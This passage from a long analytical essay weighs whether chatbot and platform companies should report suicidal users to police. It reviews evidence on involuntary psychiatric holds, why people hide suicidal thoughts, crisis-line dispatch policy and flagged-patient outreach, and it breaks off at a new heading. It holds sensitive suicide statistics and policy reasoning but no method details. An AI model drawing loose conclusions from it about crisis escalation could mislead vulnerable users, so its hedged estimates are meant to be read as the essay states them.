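On this view, a company whose product people use as therapy should accept some of a therapist's duties. OpenAI may reply that it never marketed ChatGPT as therapy, but Rottenberg's use was not unusual. NPR cites a survey in which three in ten American adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health.

The main reply is that Rottenberg already had a therapist with the power to act, and told that therapist nothing. If she confided in Harry because Harry could not have her taken to hospital, she would not have confided in a chatbot with a duty to report, and it would have had nothing to report. Other users could turn to a chatbot that does not report, or run a free model on their own computer, where no company can read their messages. Researchers have studied how often people hide suicidal thoughts for such reasons,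 but mainly with doctors and therapists.

This reply is weaker than it looks if Reiley is right. Talking to Harry may have relieved her daughter just enough that she did not tell her mother or her friend. In that case, losing him as a confidant might have led her to tell one of them, and a chatbot would do harm by keeping such secrets. But if she would otherwise have told no one, she at least got the helpline number several times from the conversations, and a company had the chance to do better. Nobody can establish which was true of her, and the answer probably differs from person to person.

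A duty to report also need not require calling the police. A phone call from a trained counsellor, made with the user's agreement, would have come closer to what Wilcox describes. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals that people could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis. Trusted Contact did not exist when Rottenberg died, and she had hidden her thoughts from the people she would most likely have named. If it had existed in the summer of 2024, she might have named one of them anyway, because she was hiking through the national parks then and had no reason to think it would matter.

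## What happens to people hospitalised against their will

Making chatbot companies report suicidal users is worthwhile only if those users fare better afterwards. Involuntary hospitalisation is the most drastic possible result of a report, and the one with the best evidence on its effects. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) estimates that American hospitals detain about 1.2 million people a year this way.

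How often people are detained depends heavily on local law and practice. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026), a review of American commitment law, reports that emergency detentions in 25 states ranged from 29 per 100,000 residents in Connecticut to 966 in Florida. States count differently, but rates of mental illness can't vary 33-fold between them. Florida's Baker Act, which lets police officers start a 72-hour hold, is the law under which Polk County's 72 examinations of pupils took place.

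Simple comparisons can't show whether a hold helps, because doctors mostly hold the people who seem most ill. Psychiatric News' *Patients Treated Involuntarily Following Onset of Psychosis or Mania Have Lower Functioning* (2026) reports worse functioning five years later among people whose first treatment was involuntary, but they may have been worse off to begin with. Detaining people at random for a trial would be unethical. Morris and Kleinman (2022) discuss these obstacles in *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* and urge states to collect data systematically.

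### Chance decides which doctor

Emanuel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and two colleagues found a way round the problem in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Welle is chief data scientist at the county's human services department, which can link hospital, court, death and employment records.

In Pennsylvania, a relative or neighbour who thinks that mental illness has made someone dangerous can phone a hotline. An official called a delegate decides whether the account justifies an evaluation. Delegates approve 84% of requests, and police officers and doctors do not need their approval. The police then take the person to an emergency department, where a physician, who need not be a psychiatrist, has two hours to begin the evaluation. The physician can hold the person for up to five days, and a court can extend the stay.

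A physician who finishes one case takes the most urgent patient waiting, so chance largely decides who evaluates whom. A physician at the 5th percentile of strictness held 64% of patients, and one at the 95th held 93%. Of the 424 physicians, 46 held every patient they evaluated.

Emanuel and colleagues used this variation as a natural experiment. For each patient, they calculated how often the physician held other patients, compared with colleagues working in the same hospital, month and time of day. They then compared patients who happened to see a strict physician with those who saw a lenient one.

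Suppose a strict physician holds 93 of every 100 patients, a lenient one holds 64, and chance has given them similar patients. They would disagree about 29 people in every 100. The other 71 would get the same decision from either physician, so any difference in outcomes must come from the 29. If the strict physician's patients have 0.29 more deaths per 100, holding those 29 people raised their risk of death by one percentage point.

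The researchers call such people judgement calls and estimate that they make up 43% of everyone evaluated. Their troubles could still be serious, and about 59% of them came to hospital on a petition that cited a suicide attempt.

The sample consists of 16,630 people aged 18 to 64 whose first evaluation took place between June 2014 and the end of 2023. Physicians held 78% of them. The researchers left out repeat evaluations because hospitals try to send returning patients to a physician who knows them. They also excluded children and older people because relatives and specialists have more say in those cases.

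### More deaths and more criminal charges

Among judgement-call patients, a hold roughly doubled the risk of both harms that it is supposed to prevent.

| Outcome within three months | Estimated risk if released | Estimated increase if held | 95% interval for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or drug overdose | 1.1% | 1.0 percentage point | about 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 2.6 percentage points | about 0.4 to 4.8 |

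The intervals, which follow from the published standard errors, are wide. The risk of death could have risen by a fifth, or to more than two and a half times what it would have been. (The paper's prose also states that a physician who is 10 percentage points stricter raises the risk of death by 0.98 points. By the paper's own tables, the figure should be about a tenth of that.)

The gap in deaths grew to 1.5 percentage points after six months and 2.4 after a year, so the hold did not merely delay deaths that would have happened anyway. However, the researchers counted suicides and overdoses together, and some of the overdoses will have been accidents, so the result doesn't show how many more people died by suicide.

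When the researchers simply compared everyone who stayed in hospital with everyone who went home, they found no significant difference in either outcome. One explanation is that a hold helps people in obvious danger but harms people whose cases are judgement calls, and the two effects cancel out. The study design can't test this because it gives no information about people whom every physician would hold. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”*, the researchers warn against concluding that all involuntary hospitalisations do more harm than good. In MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good*, republished from Public Source, Welle says that abolishing the system would be a "tragic conclusion".

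### Lost work and lost housing

A person who misses a week of work without explanation can lose their job. Emanuel and colleagues found that a hold cut judgement-call patients' earnings by $1,128 in the following quarter. Across the whole sample, people with jobs had been earning about $6,065 a quarter. They found no significant loss among people who stayed five days or less. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the past year, a hold raised the share who used one in the first month by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%, although this estimate is less certain.

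The pattern of deaths doesn't fit another possible explanation, that patients lose their tolerance to drugs in hospital and then take their old dose. In that case deaths should cluster soon after release, among people with a diagnosed drug problem. Instead, the gap widened over months, and the increase was statistically clear only among people without such a diagnosis.

The researchers also tested whether a hold connects people to treatment, the main benefit a defender would expect. They found no significant increase in outpatient visits or filled antipsychotic prescriptions, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile increase. County records don't show what happened on the wards. Morgan Shields of Washington University in St. Louis, who studies the quality of psychiatric hospitals, told Public Source that this was a "black box" and that some patients feel they have very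 good experiences there.

### Objections and replies

The psychiatrist Awais Aftab, in *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, recalls that he didn't believe the result at first and felt sure some hidden difference between patients explained it. He accepted it after studying the methods and questioning Welle. Aftab now advises doctors to discharge a patient when reasonable colleagues would disagree about a hold, though most doctors are taught the opposite. He blames fear of liability. A doctor may be sued if a patient dies after being sent home, but faces no consequences if a detained patient loses a job or dies three months later. Companies that flag users have a similar incentive.

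The most detailed criticism is *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky* by Freddie deBoer, a writer who is not a psychiatrist. He wants the paper retracted. According to Welle, deBoer credits his own time in hospital with saving his life. Welle responds to the criticism in Aftab's *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*.

The study compares patients according to the doctor they happened to meet, not according to whether they stayed in hospital. One of deBoer's objections, that the people in hospital were sicker because far more of them had a serious mental illness, therefore misses the point of the design. His doubt that chance alone matched patients with doctors is a stronger objection, since a triage nurse, for example, might steer difficult cases towards a particular physician. Welle replies that physicians' strictness was unrelated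 to their patients' recorded traits, including the reason for the petition. The paper notes one weak exception, a previous violent-crime charge, which the main analysis adjusts for.

DeBoer also points out that doctors affect patients in ways other than holding them. Different doctors take over on the ward, which answers the objection for patients who are held. But patients who go home have only the emergency physician's advice and referral. If lenient physicians are also better at talking to people in distress, part of the apparent harm of a hold is really the benefit that released patients got from a good conversation. The researchers admit that they can't directly test the assumption that physicians affect patients only through the decision to hold them.

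The method also assumes that strict doctors generally hold the same people as lenient ones, plus some more. DeBoer thinks this is unlikely, because one doctor may worry most about suicide and another about aggression. Welle says that doctors' strictness towards different kinds of patient is highly correlated. The correlations in the paper are modest, between about 0.2 and 0.4, although the small number of cases per doctor would lower the measured correlations. The effect remained when the researchers scored each doctor's strictness separately for patients who had reportedly attempted suicide and those who hadn't.

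His best point is that there were few deaths. About 0.4% of the people who went home died by suicide or overdose within three months. If the rate was similar among the others, the whole sample contained only about 70 such deaths. Welle replies that the effect would not have been statistically significant if the sample had been too small. But when events are rare, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. In three of the researchers' 19 checks, the estimated increase in deaths shrank to between 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points and was no longer significant. One of those checks counted deaths regardless of whether the person had been charged with a crime, and the other two measured physicians' strictness differently. All three estimates were still increases, so a hold probably did raise these patients' risk, though it may have less than doubled it.

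A reader of *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), the researchers' post about the study on the Liberty Street Economics blog, complained that they had found no significant effect on crime in general, or on violent-crime charges among people referred by the police. Emanuel and colleagues replied that the law concerns violence, and that there were too few police cases to show that a hold made no difference. The lack of clear evidence on police referrals matters here because emergency escalation normally goes through the police.

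Psychiatrists who defend involuntary treatment often do so on principle. In *What the Public Does Not Know About Involuntary Hospitalization* (Psychiatric Times, 2023), published before the study, the psychiatrist Daniel Morehead argues that every branch of medicine treats people without consent when they can't decide for themselves, for example when a car crash has left them unconscious. This is a good reason to treat someone who has lost the ability to choose, provided the treatment works. For people whose illness only partly impairs their judgement, Morehead calls the research "grossly inadequate".

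The results may not hold elsewhere. Allegheny County detains people at nearly the national rate, but its physicians hold an unusually large share of those they evaluate. The researchers suspect that a fatal shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012 made doctors more cautious. Where doctors hold fewer people, the borderline cases will be more serious, and some of those patients might benefit from being held. Rules also differ by state, and North Carolina requires two physicians to agree. Knopf (2026) reports in *‘The story is always the same’* that the state's leaders are trying to cut unnecessary commitments and improve follow-up care.

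### The police visit before the hospital

In Allegheny County, police pick people up for evaluation even when a worried parent made the request. A former crisis evaluator who read Aftab's essay described officers handcuffing people who had never been in trouble with the law, and citing policy and safety when asked why.

Black residents make up 13.5% of the county's population but 27% of the people evaluated, so they were about 2.4 times as likely as other residents to be in the sample. The study's figures imply that physicians held about 76% of Black patients and 78% of the others, which doesn't support Aftab's suggestion to Public Source that doctors may see Black patients as more dangerous. Much of the disparity therefore arises earlier, when somebody calls the hotline or an officer decides to bring a person in. A company that passes a name to the police adds another case at that stage.

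Physicians also sent home about a third of the people referred by police, compared with a fifth of those referred by relatives. Either officers bring in weaker cases, or a frightening situation has often calmed down by the time the person reaches the hospital.

Police visits sometimes end in death. American police killed 1,362 people with mental-health issues between 2015 and August 2020, or about 240 a year. With 1.2 million involuntary hospitalisations a year, that is one death for every 5,000, or one for every 2,500 if the police were involved in only half of them. The risk in a wellness check is probably lower still, because many visits don't end in hospital and some of the killings happened in other encounters, such as responses to suspected crimes. The count leaves out injuries and arrests, which must be much more common than deaths.

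By comparison, the Allegheny estimate is one extra death for every 100 holds among patients whose hold was a judgement call. If that is even roughly right, the weeks after a hold are far more dangerous than the encounter with police, although police killings get much more attention.

Emanuel and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of being brought in by comparing the 27 delegates who answered the hotline. Chance decides which delegate takes a call, and individual delegates approved between 73% and 95% of requests. This is the closest thing to an experiment on emergency escalation, because an official who has never met the person decides whether to send for them. The study was too small to show whether being brought in raises or lowers deaths by suicide or overdose. The estimate was an increase of 0.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about 2.3 points fewer to 3.5 points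 more. A state that kept similar records of all its calls could repeat the test with enough people to get an answer.

### Sending clinicians instead

*The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* describes critics' fears that police transport stigmatises patients, escalates the crisis and retraumatises them, particularly in communities of colour. After the study appeared, Allegheny County listed 11 measures it was taking or considering. They included a programme that sends behavioural-health workers instead of police to some 911 calls, covering 11 municipalities and two police departments. The county also planned crisis teams for areas such as downtown Pittsburgh, and a house where people could stay overnight with staff who had experienced mental illness themselves.

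The list included no results for any of these. A clinician who can calm somebody down at home may spare them both the handcuffs and the hold, but only if the clinician is less inclined than an officer to take the person to hospital. The county could find out by comparing the municipalities in the programme with the rest, before and after the change, and counting evaluations, holds, lost earnings and deaths.

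A company that calls 911 can't choose who responds, but it can tell the dispatcher that the person has written about suicidal thoughts and hasn't mentioned a weapon or threatened anyone else. That would help a dispatcher who has a clinical team available. Someone already unconscious behind a locked door still needs whoever can get there first and open it.

### How far the findings apply to a software flag

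The people in the Allegheny study had already been screened once or twice. A delegate may turn down a caller who did not personally see or hear the dangerous behaviour, and a physician then examines the patient. A company's reviewer has read some text, often without knowing the writer, and bypasses the delegate by alerting the police. People who reach hospital this way may on average be at lower risk than the study's patients, and so have less to gain from a hold. The researchers estimated that deaths rose most among the patients doctors were least inclined to hold, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

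However, most wellness checks probably don't end in a hold. The only comparable figure is from Polk County, where about one in seven of the school alerts that officers handled led to an involuntary examination. Those alerts concerned children, whom the Allegheny study left out. *Fear, Force, and Inequality* (Sears, 2026), an article for the advocacy site Mad in America, reports research finding that physical restraint traumatises children, so their age may not protect them from harm.

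If, as a rough guide, one in seven visits ends in a hold and each hold adds one percentage point to the risk of death, a thousand visits would cause about 1.4 deaths. On the imaginary platform, 12.6% of visits, or 126 in a thousand, reach someone in an emergency. If all of those people were attempting suicide, and one attempt in 10 to 20 is fatal, the visits could prevent between 6 and 13 deaths. The deaths caused by holds would offset between a tenth and a quarter of that benefit.

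This calculation is generous to escalation, since it assumes that officers always arrive in time and that nobody makes a later, fatal attempt. Even so, the visits do more harm than good if the positive predictive value (PPV) is below a threshold somewhere between 1.4% and 2.9%. A company that sent police to everyone who mentioned suicidal thoughts would very likely be below that range, while one that sent them only to people who wrote that an attempt had begun would probably be well above it.

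The critic also argues that a visit can harm even people who are really in danger. The best support for this comes from the patients whose petitions cited a suicide attempt. Somebody who knew them or had seen them had reported a crisis, so they were not false alarms in the ordinary sense, yet a hold seems to have made things worse in the judgement-call group as a whole. A more accurate classifier would bring more such people to hospital, and some of them would be worse off for it, which means B in the decision rule may be negative for them.

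The argument applies more to psychiatric detention than to emergency rescue. When an ambulance crew revives somebody, the benefit comes before any physician considers detention, and the study gives no reason to doubt that benefit. The study also compares detention with going home after an evaluation, usually with a referral to outpatient care. People whom nobody visits get neither the evaluation nor the referral. A defender of escalation could therefore accept the Allegheny results and still support sending help when a suicide attempt is under way, while asking hospitals to send home more of the patients whose need for detention is a judgement call.

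## Whether people hide suicidal thoughts when disclosure can bring the police

Emergency escalation directly harms people who get police visits or hospital holds, and it may also discourage others from disclosing suicidal thoughts if they learn that confiding in a website, a helpline or a chatbot can bring officers to the door. A classifier can't flag a person in danger who writes nothing, and that person also misses any comfort or advice the conversation would have brought. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people say or seek less because they fear being watched or punished. Some Twitter users predicted that they would react this way to Samaritans Radar, and at least one pupil in Oklahoma did so under Gaggle, but a few complaints can't show how common the reaction is.

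### What clients keep from their therapists

Much of the research on concealment concerns what people hide from therapists and doctors, who can start an involuntary hospital hold. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, asked 66 psychotherapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist to explain why in short essays. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalisation. Shame and embarrassment mattered less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled.

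All 66 clients had already concealed something, so their answers show why people hide suicidal thoughts but not how many do. Blanchard also acknowledges in a doctoral thesis on the subject that men and minority clients are under-represented in the sample. Many of the clients believed that even mild suicidal thoughts would put them in hospital, and Blanchard and Farber suspect that such beliefs are often exaggerated. If so, therapists could encourage some clients to disclose by explaining exactly what triggers an involuntary hold. A company could do the same only if it had a narrow rule and published it, and Facebook never published one.

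Younger people give similar reasons, though less often. In a survey of young Australians for *Non-disclosing youth*, about a quarter worried that a mental-health professional would not keep suicidal thoughts confidential, and about 16% thought the thoughts would pass. One student interviewed for *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* hesitated to be honest with a counsellor because they were studying outside their home state and did not know the local reporting laws.

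Some people disclose suicidal thoughts but hide how close they are to acting on them. *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, describes a participant who did this with a therapist. A classifier reading the same account would rate it as mild. Such concealment especially undermines a company's attempt to limit police visits to people with a plan, because a frightened person may leave out the plan.

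Many people stay silent for reasons that have little to do with the police. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* reports the reasons people gave, after taking an online self-test, for being unlikely to contact the helpline. Among 1,083 whose scores indicated severe suicidal thoughts, the most common reason, given by 259, was that talking would not help. Another 151 feared the conversation. A promise never to call the police would probably not persuade someone who believes talking will not help.

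### Helpline callers and the 988 rule

The clearest test case outside a clinic is 988, the US suicide and crisis line, which more than 200 local centres answer by phone, text and chat. Under 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), counsellors may send emergency services without the person's consent only as a last resort, when the person is already attempting suicide or is at imminent risk and unwilling or unable to stay safe. In those cases, counsellors must request emergency services even without consent.

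The rule was a response to crisis centres' failure to act. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024) recounts a study in which researchers listened to calls at American crisis centres in 2003 and 2004. They heard 33 suicide attempts in progress, and the centres sent emergency services to six. Their network then wrote guidelines for callers at imminent risk.

Drapeau, who works for the line's administrator, Vibrant Emotional Health, also gives the best available figures on how often counsellors now send help. Counsellors at centres that reported data for the four fiscal years to 2023 sent help on 2.0% of nearly 2 million calls. They did so without the caller's agreement on 16,402 calls, or about one in 120 of the total. Reporting was voluntary, and only 20 of these centres still took part by the last quarter.

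That average includes everyone who rang about loneliness or a bad day. Among the callers whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk, one in four had emergency services sent against their wishes. A suicidal person who wonders whether to ring is therefore right to think the risk much higher than the "less than two percent" in 988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers texters and chatters*. The same statement puts the share of dispatches with the caller's consent at over half. At the reporting centres the true figure was 43%, or just over half if one leaves out the callers whom responders never found. (At the national back-up centres, which take overflow calls, it was 52% of all dispatches.)

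Drapeau cites an April 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults by the Pew Charitable Trusts and Ipsos, in which 41% worried that using the 988 crisis line would bring the police, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail. The poll measured worry, and many worried people may call anyway.

For *The Problem With 988* (2024), Leigh, Latty and colleagues surveyed 210 people who had been through a mental-health crisis, 106 of them transgender, and interviewed 26. Seventy-five of those surveyed said they were unlikely to contact a hotline in future. Of these, 66 did not want to deal with emergency responders, including police, 60 did not want to go to a psychiatric hospital, and only 26 disliked telling a stranger their troubles. Among the 47 transgender people who were unlikely to call, 43 gave emergency responders as a reason.

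Trans Lifeline, a helpline for transgender people, published and helped fund the study, which calls for an end to all intervention without consent. Half the respondents were transgender, so they don't represent 988's callers in general. The study is better evidence about transgender people, who have particular reasons to fear the police. One interviewee has constant suicidal thoughts and calls to keep them from becoming dangerous, but finds that the word "suicide" alarms counsellors. Another wanted hotlines to be open about their policy so that "if you want to or need to lie, you can."

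Leigh and colleagues also think that 988 understates how often it sends the police. They cite a survey in which 21 states reported that crisis lines sent officers on an average of 3.6% of calls. The survey included lines outside the 988 network, and the median state reported 2.0%, so the survey doesn't contradict Drapeau as plainly as they suggest.

Some people in danger accept help. In a 2012 study that Drapeau summarises, counsellors at eight centres persuaded 30% of callers who were attempting suicide to accept emergency services, and sent help to another 47% who had not agreed. Many of the 47% may later have been grateful, as deBoer is for his time in hospital, and many may never have rung again, but the figures do not distinguish between them.

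### Support for detection, with conditions

People who have attempted suicide often favour software that looks for warning signs. Areán, Pratap and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories*, interviewed 62 people in Washington State who had attempted suicide and had recently been in hospital. Of the 59 who answered, 68% thought that using search histories to detect risk could be useful. But 58% raised doubts about accuracy, particularly false alarms and their consequences, and 32% raised privacy concerns. Participants worried most about emergency services. One had no objection as long as a SWAT team didn't turn up at the door. More than half liked the idea of a direct link to a crisis counsellor, or to friends or family.

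In *The steps that young people and suicide prevention professionals think*, Robinson, Thorn and colleagues (2023) asked 43 young Australians, most of whom had their own experience of self-harm or suicide, whether social media companies should use AI to identify users at risk. Two thirds agreed, as did 64% of 22 professionals. The researchers classed both results as low endorsement because they fell below 70%. The samples are small, and people who agree that a company should identify users at risk may not agree that it should call the police.

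*Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation* (Ma, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger Australian survey of 1,300 adults and 553 people who had used Lifeline, the national crisis line. About half of each group said they would be less likely to use Lifeline if it used automation, for example to monitor callers' distress. Most of those who explained why wanted to talk to a real person and assumed that a machine would replace the counsellor, although the question was only about automation that would help the counsellor. Privacy was the second most common reason, but far fewer people gave it. One woman feared that an automatic alert could bring police or an ambulance when the caller only wanted someone to listen. The finding that about half would be less likely to use the service is therefore not proof that people fear being reported.

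### Why people tell a chatbot instead

The most recent evidence on chatbots is *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 202 American adults with recent mental-health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71% were in therapy or on psychiatric medication.

One in five participants had turned to AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could look after him if the participant were hospitalised. But the most common reason, at 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person, and only 6% gave distrust or fear of the care system as their most important reason.

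The researchers also asked participants to rank six ways a chatbot could respond to somebody who says they are thinking about killing themselves. An immediate connection to a human was the first choice of 22% and the last choice of 25%. The researchers then scored how far each person preferred crisis resources or a human over continued conversation, from −3 to +3. People without recent suicidal thoughts averaged +1.30, people with them +0.54, and people with two or more signs of high risk +0.07. The preference was weakest among those most likely to need outside help, though a score near zero means indifference. The most drastic option on the list was talking to a person, and the gap might have been wider if the list had included a police visit.

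None of this shows what people would tell a chatbot that might report them. Researchers do not appear to have run an experiment testing whether users disclose less after reading a notice that staff may review their chats and call for help. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It published the estimate after explaining that staff read some conversations and after Altman had written about contacting the authorities, so users had not stopped confiding. But this is weak evidence about the effect of the announcements, because the company published no comparable figure from before them and most users probably never read them.

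### What people do when somebody is watching

Almost all the findings so far rest on what people say they feel or would do. There is less evidence of what they actually do, and it is more mixed.

Some of the evidence shows that people choose what to reveal according to who is asking. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a phone interview less than 24 hours later. Fear of consequences would explain this, but so would embarrassment or an improvement in mood between the two reports. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* (2018), a study at the health system Kaiser Permanente Washington, began with patients who had reported no suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. Some may have been hiding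 suicidal thoughts, while others may not have had any yet.

Areán and colleagues asked their participants to share their Google search histories in confidence, for research only. Leaving aside people with technical problems or no Google account, 26 agreed and 15 refused. More than a third of a group that mostly liked the idea of detection would not share their own data, even with researchers who were not going to send anyone. One participant always searched in private mode so that Google could not see. In Leigh and colleagues' interviews, one person still called hotlines but had begun hiding their caller ID after a hotline sent the police by mistake, which meant that nobody could find them in an emergency.

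Research on surveillance offers a larger but less direct example. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views dropped after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by US intelligence became public, and the longer-term trend worsened too. This is good evidence that people can change their behaviour because they believe somebody is watching, even when nobody has punished them, but it can't be used to estimate how many people would hide suicidal thoughts. It is easy to stop looking something up, whereas a person in despair may need to talk badly enough to accept the risk. Alternatively, they may have a job and children to lose and be more careful than the Wikipedia readers were.

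Demand for the 988 crisis line suggests otherwise. GAO, the US government's audit office, counts about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats between July 2022 and September 2025, with call volume up by about 87%. Millions of people evidently contact 988 even though its rules allow police visits without consent. But the short number was new and widely advertised, which may explain some of the growth, and the total doesn't include people who stayed away.

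### How silence lowers sensitivity

The imaginary platform's classifier flags 80% of the 1,000 users who are in an emergency each month. That 80% assumes that people in danger go on writing as they did before. If a share c of them stop writing anything that the software could recognise, it can flag only the rest:

effective sensitivity = classifier's sensitivity × (1 − c)

The classifier has not changed. The table shows the loss after human review, again assuming that reviewers keep 90% of the true flags and pass on about 5,000 false ones. The values of c are illustrative because no study has measured c.

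| Share of people in danger who fall silent | Effective sensitivity before review | People in an emergency whom reviewers pass on | PPV after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 720 | 12.6% |
| 10% | 72% | 648 | 11.5% |
| 30% | 56% | 504 | 9.2% |
| 50% | 40% | 360 | 6.7% |

If 30% of the 1,000 people hide their suicidal thoughts, the platform misses 496 of them instead of 280. If a well-aimed visit has benefit B and a needless one does harm B/20, the monthly surplus falls from 470B to about 254B. PPV would be higher if other users also stopped joking about suicide, because there would be fewer false alarms, but the platform would miss the same people.

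The larger loss may fall on people who were never in an emergency. Suppose 200,000 of the platform's users have suicidal thoughts in a given month, and one in ten keeps quiet for fear of the police. If each of those 20,000 loses a fortieth of B, because a friend never replies or a helpline number never appears, the total is 500B, more than the surplus. The loss could be much smaller, or even turn into a gain, if people who stop confiding online tell someone close to them instead, as Reiley believes her daughter might have done.

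A company could not tell from its own tests whether fear of the police had stopped users from disclosing suicidal thoughts, because it measures sensitivity only on messages that people have written. To find out, it could introduce a clear notice about police referrals in some regions before others and compare how often users in the two groups of regions mention suicidal thoughts. It would also have to count requests for a helpline, because a drop in explicit messages could otherwise be mistaken for an improvement in users' mental health.

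## Whether contacting people flagged as at risk prevents suicide

A company could accept that some users stay silent and some are needlessly held in hospital if the police visits it requests prevented enough deaths, but nobody has measured whether they do. PubMed, the main index of medical research, appears to contain no controlled study of deaths or suicide attempts among people whom a social network flagged and reported to the police. Facebook has been making such reports since 2017.

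The closest evidence comes from health care studies in which a model or questionnaire identified patients at risk and a clinic offered them a call, a course or a letter, which they were free to ignore. Because none of these studies involved police visits, they can't show whether forced contact works. They show what willing clinicians can do for patients their clinic already knows, which is probably easier than helping strangers.

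### A French trial on Facebook Messenger

*Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève, Leloup and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that is under way on a social network. People aged 18 to 25 can contact the service, called ELIOS, through Facebook Messenger. An automatic reply sends them to a website that explains the study and asks for their consent. Participants are then randomly assigned to receive either a reply from a nurse or psychologist or only a page listing doctors, clinics and the national helpline.

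By December 2025 the team had recruited 375 of its target of 386 people, and it expects to publish results in early 2027. It designed the trial to detect a two-point difference in the intensity of suicidal thoughts after three months, on a scale that runs to 25. The trial is far too small to detect an effect on deaths.

ELIOS tests contact with people at risk but not the flagging that would identify them, because everyone in the trial wrote in first. Morgiève and colleagues cite research in which people became less likely to seek help as their distress grew, which is a good reason for a platform to look for them. They suggest that ELIOS could later be connected to software that finds users at risk, though they think this would need a closer look at the ethics. Liu and colleagues did combine flagging and contact on Weibo, but only to test whether the approach was feasible and acceptable.

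### The veterans whom a model picks out

The US Department of Veterans Affairs flags patients at risk of suicide and offers them help on a much larger scale, through a programme called REACH VET that began nationally in 2017. Each month a model scores everyone who has used the department's health service in the past two years, using their diagnoses, medication, appointments and earlier suicide attempts. The programme flags the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk, or about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. Because the score comes from records, a patient who hides suicidal thoughts can still get a high one.

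A coordinator passes the name to a clinician, who reviews the patient's treatment and gets in touch. The clinician may offer closer monitoring or a safety plan, which lists the patient's warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. Clinicians tried to contact 43% of flagged patients in March 2017 and 86% by December 2018. They reached about seven in ten of the patients they tried to contact.

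McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, had to separate the effect of this outreach from regression to the mean, which also affected the Weibo results, because the model flags people when their records look worst. They ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to find the patients it would have flagged then. In both periods they also followed patients in the next tier of risk, just below the cut-off. The comparison covered 173,313 people.

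The table shows how the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt changed from the six months before the flag to the six months after.

| Period | Top 0.1% of risk | Next tier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | down 7 points | down 3 points | 4 points |
| During the programme | down 10 points | down 4 points | 6 points |

Without a comparison group, the programme could have been credited with a fall of ten percentage points. Seven of those points appeared when nobody was contacting people, and allowing for the next tier as well leaves two points attributable to the programme. The Tree Hole volunteers, Gaggle and the Uttar Pradesh police all count lives saved without a comparison group.

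McCarthy and colleagues prefer an estimate of five points, which adjusts for age and sex. The groups hardly differed in either, so the adjustment probably changed the result through the statistical model it used, and two points is the safer estimate. They also found about 0.3 more completed appointments per patient, 0.08 fewer psychiatric admissions and more new safety plans. The effect on attempts may be larger than it looks, because clinicians who pay closer attention to a patient will hear about more attempts. But the groups were already following slightly different trends before the flag, and the design didn't completely remove this difference.

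The study found no effect on deaths. Of 30,288 patients flagged by June 2018, 84 (0.28%) died by suicide within six months, compared with 0.25% in the earlier period.

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no link between the programme and suicide. They estimated that suicide risk was 25% higher after one year and 8% lower after two, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. They calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients. They also suggest that a programme could reduce attempts without reducing deaths, because people who die by suicide tend to be older, more often male and in worse physical health than people who survive an attempt. If so, prevented attempts cannot simply be converted into prevented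 deaths, as they were in the rough estimates for Gaggle and Uttar Pradesh.

Even if contacting flagged veterans prevented some suicides, the programme could not have lowered the total number of veterans' suicides by much. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* reports that the model missed 98% of the deaths by suicide, and that 0.05% of the veterans it flagged died by suicide.

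REACH VET combined the flag, the contact and the care, so McCarthy and colleagues could not tell which part mattered. A social network could copy the flag and the contact, but it has no clinician who knows the person and no appointment to offer. The programme is also a poor precedent for emergency escalation because psychiatric admissions fell, whereas escalation tends to bring more people into hospital.

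### An online course that did worse than nothing extra

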